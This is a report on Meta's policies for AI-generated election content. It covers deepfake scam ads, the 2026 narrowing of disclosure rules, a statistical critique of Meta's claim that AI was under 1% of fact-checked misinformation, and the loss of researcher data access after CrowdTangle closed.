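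Many of the ads used deepfakes, including videos of Trump, Elon Musk and Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. But the $49 million covers all the advertisers' political ads, with or without AI. One account, called Relief Eligibility Center, ran a video in which Trump appeared to promise every American $5,000. It targeted people over 65 and reached an estimated audience of more than a million. The Tech Transparency Project found no AI disclosure in this account's deepfake ads or their disclaimers.

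Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous year, but 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025. Six accounts had each spent over $1 million before Meta disabled them or they disappeared. Meta declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project. It told The New York Times that it enforced its rules vigorously and would invest in new technical defences, and that scammers "constantly evolve their tactics" to avoid detection.

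That describes scammers fairly, but these ads had gone through Meta's process for political advertisers, which in the United States requires an official ID and a postal address. When Meta removed the Trump video, it cited its policy on unacceptable business practices, and the disclosure rule seems to have played no part.

### The rule in 2026

On 1 June 2026 Meta began checking ads, including political ones, for signs of other companies' AI tools. In principle, this meant it no longer relied entirely on advertisers to disclose AI media made with those tools. Social Media Today reported that the system looks for C2PA and similar metadata, so an advertiser can evade it by removing the metadata, as users can with ordinary posts.

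Meta puts the resulting "AI info" label on the "About this ad" screen, which viewers reach through the three-dot menu. Pavón, a director of monetization policy at Meta, called the menu a natural place for it because people already go there to learn why they are seeing an ad. As with the hidden labels on ordinary posts, viewers who don't open the menu don't see the label.

Political advertisers must still disclose some altered media, but the requirement is now narrower. The change log in Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* shows that the requirement changed in the same revision that announced automatic detection. It used to cover media that was "digitally created or altered", and now covers only media created or edited with third-party generative AI tools. If a campaign uses ordinary editing software to slow down a recording of its opponent so that she sounds drunk, it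 no longer has to disclose the edit, as it did under the old rule.

With this change, Meta gave up the main way its ad rule went further than the accord. It also moved away from the Oversight Board's advice to stop basing its rules on how a fake was made. The change matters more in the United States, where Meta had already ended the fact-checking that could have stopped such an ad.

For the US midterms, Meta kept an older safeguard that does not depend on detecting AI. It said it would block new political ads in the final week of the campaign because there might be too little time to contest their claims. Ads that had already run at least once could continue. The block should stop a last-minute fake if the advertiser declares the ad political or Meta recognises that it is.

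In some places Meta no longer sells political ads. It stopped delivering them in the European Union on 6 October 2025, except for voting information from election authorities. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames the EU's new regulation on political advertising, which it says created "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". Meta also refuses ads about state and local elections in Washington state.

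Meta no longer runs political ads in the EU, so a campaign there can't comply with the disclosure rule by declaring an AI-made ad. The remaining advertisers conceal the political purpose of their ads, and Meta still has trouble finding them. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reported on 181 ads, of which Meta had classified and removed only 19 as political. The others avoided explicit party branding and promoted things like surveys and local events, so some may have been legitimate.

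Evidence from national elections is clearer. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes research showing that Meta and TikTok repeatedly sold political ads to candidates and anonymous buyers around Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026. In Hungary, which voted in April, Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* found that Meta often removed individual ads quickly but showed no sign of linking identical videos when advertisers relaunched them. The civil liberties group Liberties had already found advertisers there promoting AI-generated campaign material as non-political.

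## The claim that AI was under 1% of misinformation, and who could check it

On 3 December 2024, four weeks after the US election, Meta's Clegg wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that "ratings on AI content related to elections, politics and social topics" made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation" during the election period in the major elections he listed.

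The eleven elections listed were in the United States, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, the European Union, France, the United Kingdom, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil. Bangladesh, Pakistan and Indonesia had voted before Meta signed the accord. Iraqi Kurdistan was not on the list, so the vote-rigging audio from there would not have counted.

Clegg concluded that the feared risks of AI "did not materialize in a significant way". He may well have been right, but the percentage supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to.

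### Taking the fraction apart

The figure is fact-checkers' ratings of AI content about elections, politics and social topics as a share of all the misinformation they identified. That total covers every subject, including miracle cures and celebrity hoaxes as well as voting.

The choice of base matters a great deal. These numbers are invented:

| Subject | Items rated as misinformation | Made with AI |
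|---|---|---|
| Elections, politics and social topics | 2,000 | 90 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 210 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 |

Clegg's method divides the 90 AI fakes about politics by all 10,000 pieces of misinformation, which gives 0.9 percent. AI's share of political misinformation is 90 out of 2,000, or 4.5 percent. AI's share of all misinformation is 3 percent, which is also higher than Clegg's figure because his method leaves out AI fakes on other subjects when it counts AI content, but includes them in the total.

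Some headlines nonetheless reported that AI made up less than 1 percent of election misinformation, but Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* kept to Clegg's wording. The true share could also have been under 1 percent, but Clegg didn't publish the counts needed to calculate it. He didn't give the number of AI ratings, the total or a breakdown by country. He also didn't explain how Meta decided that a rated post was AI, or whether it counted a fact-check once or for every copy of the post.

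### What the figure leaves out

The percentage counts only posts that fact-checkers rated, and Meta's partners could review only a tiny part of what people posted. It would still be accurate if they missed AI fakes and ordinary falsehoods at the same rate, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Fact-checkers may have prioritized deepfakes because they were newsworthy, which would raise the figure, or skipped cloned voices because audio is hard to verify, which would lower it.

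Some AI content may also have gone unrecognised. Meta's software could not detect AI audio, so if fact-checkers rated a cloned voice False without identifying it as AI, it would have been included in the misinformation total but not in the AI count.

Meta exempts what office-holders and candidates say in their own posts and ads from fact-checking, reasoning that a private company should not referee political debate. If a politician shares someone else's picture or video that fact-checkers have already debunked, Meta can still show it to fewer people. But a campaign's own AI video is exempt, so on Facebook a candidate's original fakes would be among the least likely to appear in Clegg's count. Axios thought the most problematic deepfakes were the ones that people in power share, such as the AI images of Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing Trump, which he posted on his own network, Truth Social.

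The figure also does not reflect how many people saw each item, so a fake with 40 views could count as much as one with four million.

### The rest of Meta's case

Clegg also wrote that in the month before election day, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, their running mates JD Vance and Tim Walz, and Biden. It is unclear how many of these users meant to deceive anybody, how many similar requests got through, or how many people went on to use another company's tool. Still, Meta made a real contribution by keeping its popular free generator from becoming an easy source of candidate deepfakes.

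Clegg's evidence on covert influence operations is better. Meta took down around 20 new networks in 2024 and found that they had made "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" from generative AI. He explains, persuasively, that Meta looks for suspicious behaviour, such as fake accounts working together, so better pictures or prose do not make a network harder to find. Most networks also struggled to attract a genuine audience, and AI did not solve that problem. Meta removed one, run mainly from the Transnistria region of Moldova, before it built any real following.

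Outsiders can examine part of this evidence. Meta publishes reports on the networks it removes, and it has listed more than 6,000 web domains belonging to Doppelganger, a long-running operation that imitates news and government sites. But outsiders can't tell from Meta's takedowns how much of the activity moved elsewhere. Clegg acknowledged that several operations had shifted to platforms with fewer safeguards. Fabricated videos about the US election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, first appeared on X and Telegram.

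According to Axios, Clegg also told reporters he had not seen much activity by bad actors trying to game the rules on labelling AI images in ads. That is harder to accept, because only weeks earlier Meta had answered ProPublica's questions about undisclosed deepfakes in political ads.

### What independent counts found

Researchers who used other methods mostly agreed with Clegg that there were fewer AI fakes than people had feared. The closest comparison with his figure comes from the News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The nonprofit catalogued 941 viral falsehoods about the US election and found that 6 percent involved AI. A larger share, 16 percent (147), were assertions with no evidence at all.

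That 6 percent does not contradict Clegg, because it is a share of election falsehoods only. But if AI also accounted for 6 percent of political misinformation on Meta's platforms, Clegg's figure would require political misinformation to be less than a sixth of everything the fact-checkers flagged. That seems low for election periods, especially with "social topics" included. More likely, AI's share was smaller across Meta's eleven elections than in the American sample, or Meta failed to recognise some of the AI content.

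The News Literacy Project's *Track the trends*, published when the nonprofit's database held 672 examples, also described people dismissing real photographs as AI-generated, including pictures of large crowds at Harris's rallies. Counts of fakes don't include these false claims, and the accord's definition doesn't cover them.

Another approach is to examine what AI added to each fake. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a worldwide list compiled by the magazine WIRED. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. Many of these were campaign materials. In one case, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters.

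Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making each of the 39 deceptive fakes without AI, using actors or video editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video on the list turned out to use a hired actor and no AI. They concluded that the supply of fakes matters less than people's demand for claims that fit their existing views, and that AI does little to make distribution cheaper.

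A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but AI can cost far less. The man who made the Biden robocall told reporters that it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. That difference would matter to someone making hundreds of fakes for local races, which a list of known cases may easily miss. The Knight review also left financial scams out of its argument. Four of the 78 cases were deepfakes of politicians used for fraud, much like the ads ProPublica found on Meta.

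The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted only fakes that had gone viral. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the institute found 16 confirmed cases in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections. The institute told the UK Parliament that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes tended to reinforce partisan divides rather than sway undecided voters. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the institute's finding of "far higher" volumes in the US campaign, though the institute still called them relatively moderate.

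All of these counts depend on somebody noticing a fake and recording it. Brennen and colleagues at NYU argue that the data are too sparse to justify either alarm or reassurance. Their own database held 71 examples, and three others each held fewer than 100. Researchers at Purdue University, who included posts by ordinary users, had collected just under 500, going back to 2017. The NYU team thought that declaring political misinformation "not an AI problem", as the Knight review did, was as rash as predicting disaster had been.

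Their objection is strong against any claim about AI's share of misinformation or its effect on voters. It is weaker against the narrower claim that no AI fake spread widely through a large national electorate unnoticed, since journalists spent the year looking for one. The available counts cannot rule out many smaller fakes, particularly in local races or in languages with few fact-checkers.

### CrowdTangle and its replacement

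The data was thin partly because researchers had lost access to much of what they once collected from the platforms. The best-known loss was CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Facebook bought in 2016 and offered free to newsrooms and researchers. A reporter could enter a phrase or a link and see which public pages, groups and accounts had posted it, when, and how many reactions, comments and shares each post received. Live displays showed which posts were quickly gaining engagement, so an election monitor could spot a false story while it was still spreading.

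In March 2024, less than a month after signing the accord, Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle. It did so on 14 August, twelve weeks before the US election.

The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, is in some ways the better tool. It shows how many times people viewed a post, while CrowdTangle mainly showed how many people reacted to it. But Meta restricts it to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions, who must apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan. Most commercial newsrooms do not qualify, although they had been among CrowdTangle's heaviest users.

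More than 100 research and advocacy groups signed an open letter, organised by the Mozilla Foundation, asking Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until at least January 2025. Meta replied that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of activity on its platforms and that the library offered better data. Meta was right that reactions are a poor measure of what people see, and that was a good reason to build the library. But Meta did not have to close CrowdTangle in the middle of an election year, before most newsrooms had a replacement. Even Frazier, who gave AI companies credit for their election safeguards, complained in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (2025) that Meta had thrown CrowdTangle "into the dustbin".

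Meta's closure of CrowdTangle weakened outside checking in an election year, but it did not break the accord. None of the eight commitments guarantees outsiders access to data, and Meta could cite the Meta Content Library as a form of engagement with academics. CrowdTangle held no tally of fact-checkers' ratings, so outsiders could not have used it to recompute Clegg's percentage. It would have helped them study what the percentage leaves out, such as how widely a known fake had spread and how many copies were still circulating.

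The Turing researchers also wanted better access. In UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024), their lead author, Sam Stockwell, welcomed the lack of evidence that AI had changed an election result, but warned against complacency and said researchers urgently needed more platform data.

### The European Commission's case

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give certain researchers access to public data. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes public data as information visible on the platform's public interface, such as the number of likes or comments on a post.

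The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, partly because it was concerned that the planned closure of CrowdTangle would leave outsiders with no effective way to monitor elections in real time. Meta added public CrowdTangle dashboards for the European Parliament elections that June, then shut them down with the rest of the tool in August.

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). RTÉ reported that Meta disagreed with any suggestion that it had broken the law (*EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*). Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its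 worldwide annual turnover.

More than a year later, the Commission had still not resolved the matter, according to Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, but these cover how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the inquiry into election monitoring was continuing. Asked why other investigations had not led to similar agreements, a Commission spokesperson said that platforms had not offered strong enough commitments.

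The European Commission took a further step against Meta on 3 December 2026, but it concerned scam ads, including those with AI fakes of public figures. X, another signatory of the accord, has made more progress than Meta on data access. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it had approved X's plan to open data to researchers, but only after ruling that X had broken the law (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

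### The end of fact-checking in the United States

Clegg's figure relied on fact-checkers' ratings, which data access in Europe would not restore in the United States. On 7 January 2025, five weeks after his statement, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking there and rely on Community Notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased.

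Clegg had hinted at part of the reasoning in December, when he wrote that Meta's "error rates are too high" and that it removed harmless posts too often. But his main statistical evidence that AI had done little harm was the fact-checkers' ratings, and he had called Meta's existing policies and processes sufficient.

Meta's US fact-checking programme ended in April 2025, so the company no longer has the ratings of AI content or the total of fact-checked misinformation that it would need to repeat the calculation for an American election. It could count Community Notes on AI posts instead, but a note needs support from people with opposing views, so the count would tend to miss fakes that divide people along party lines.
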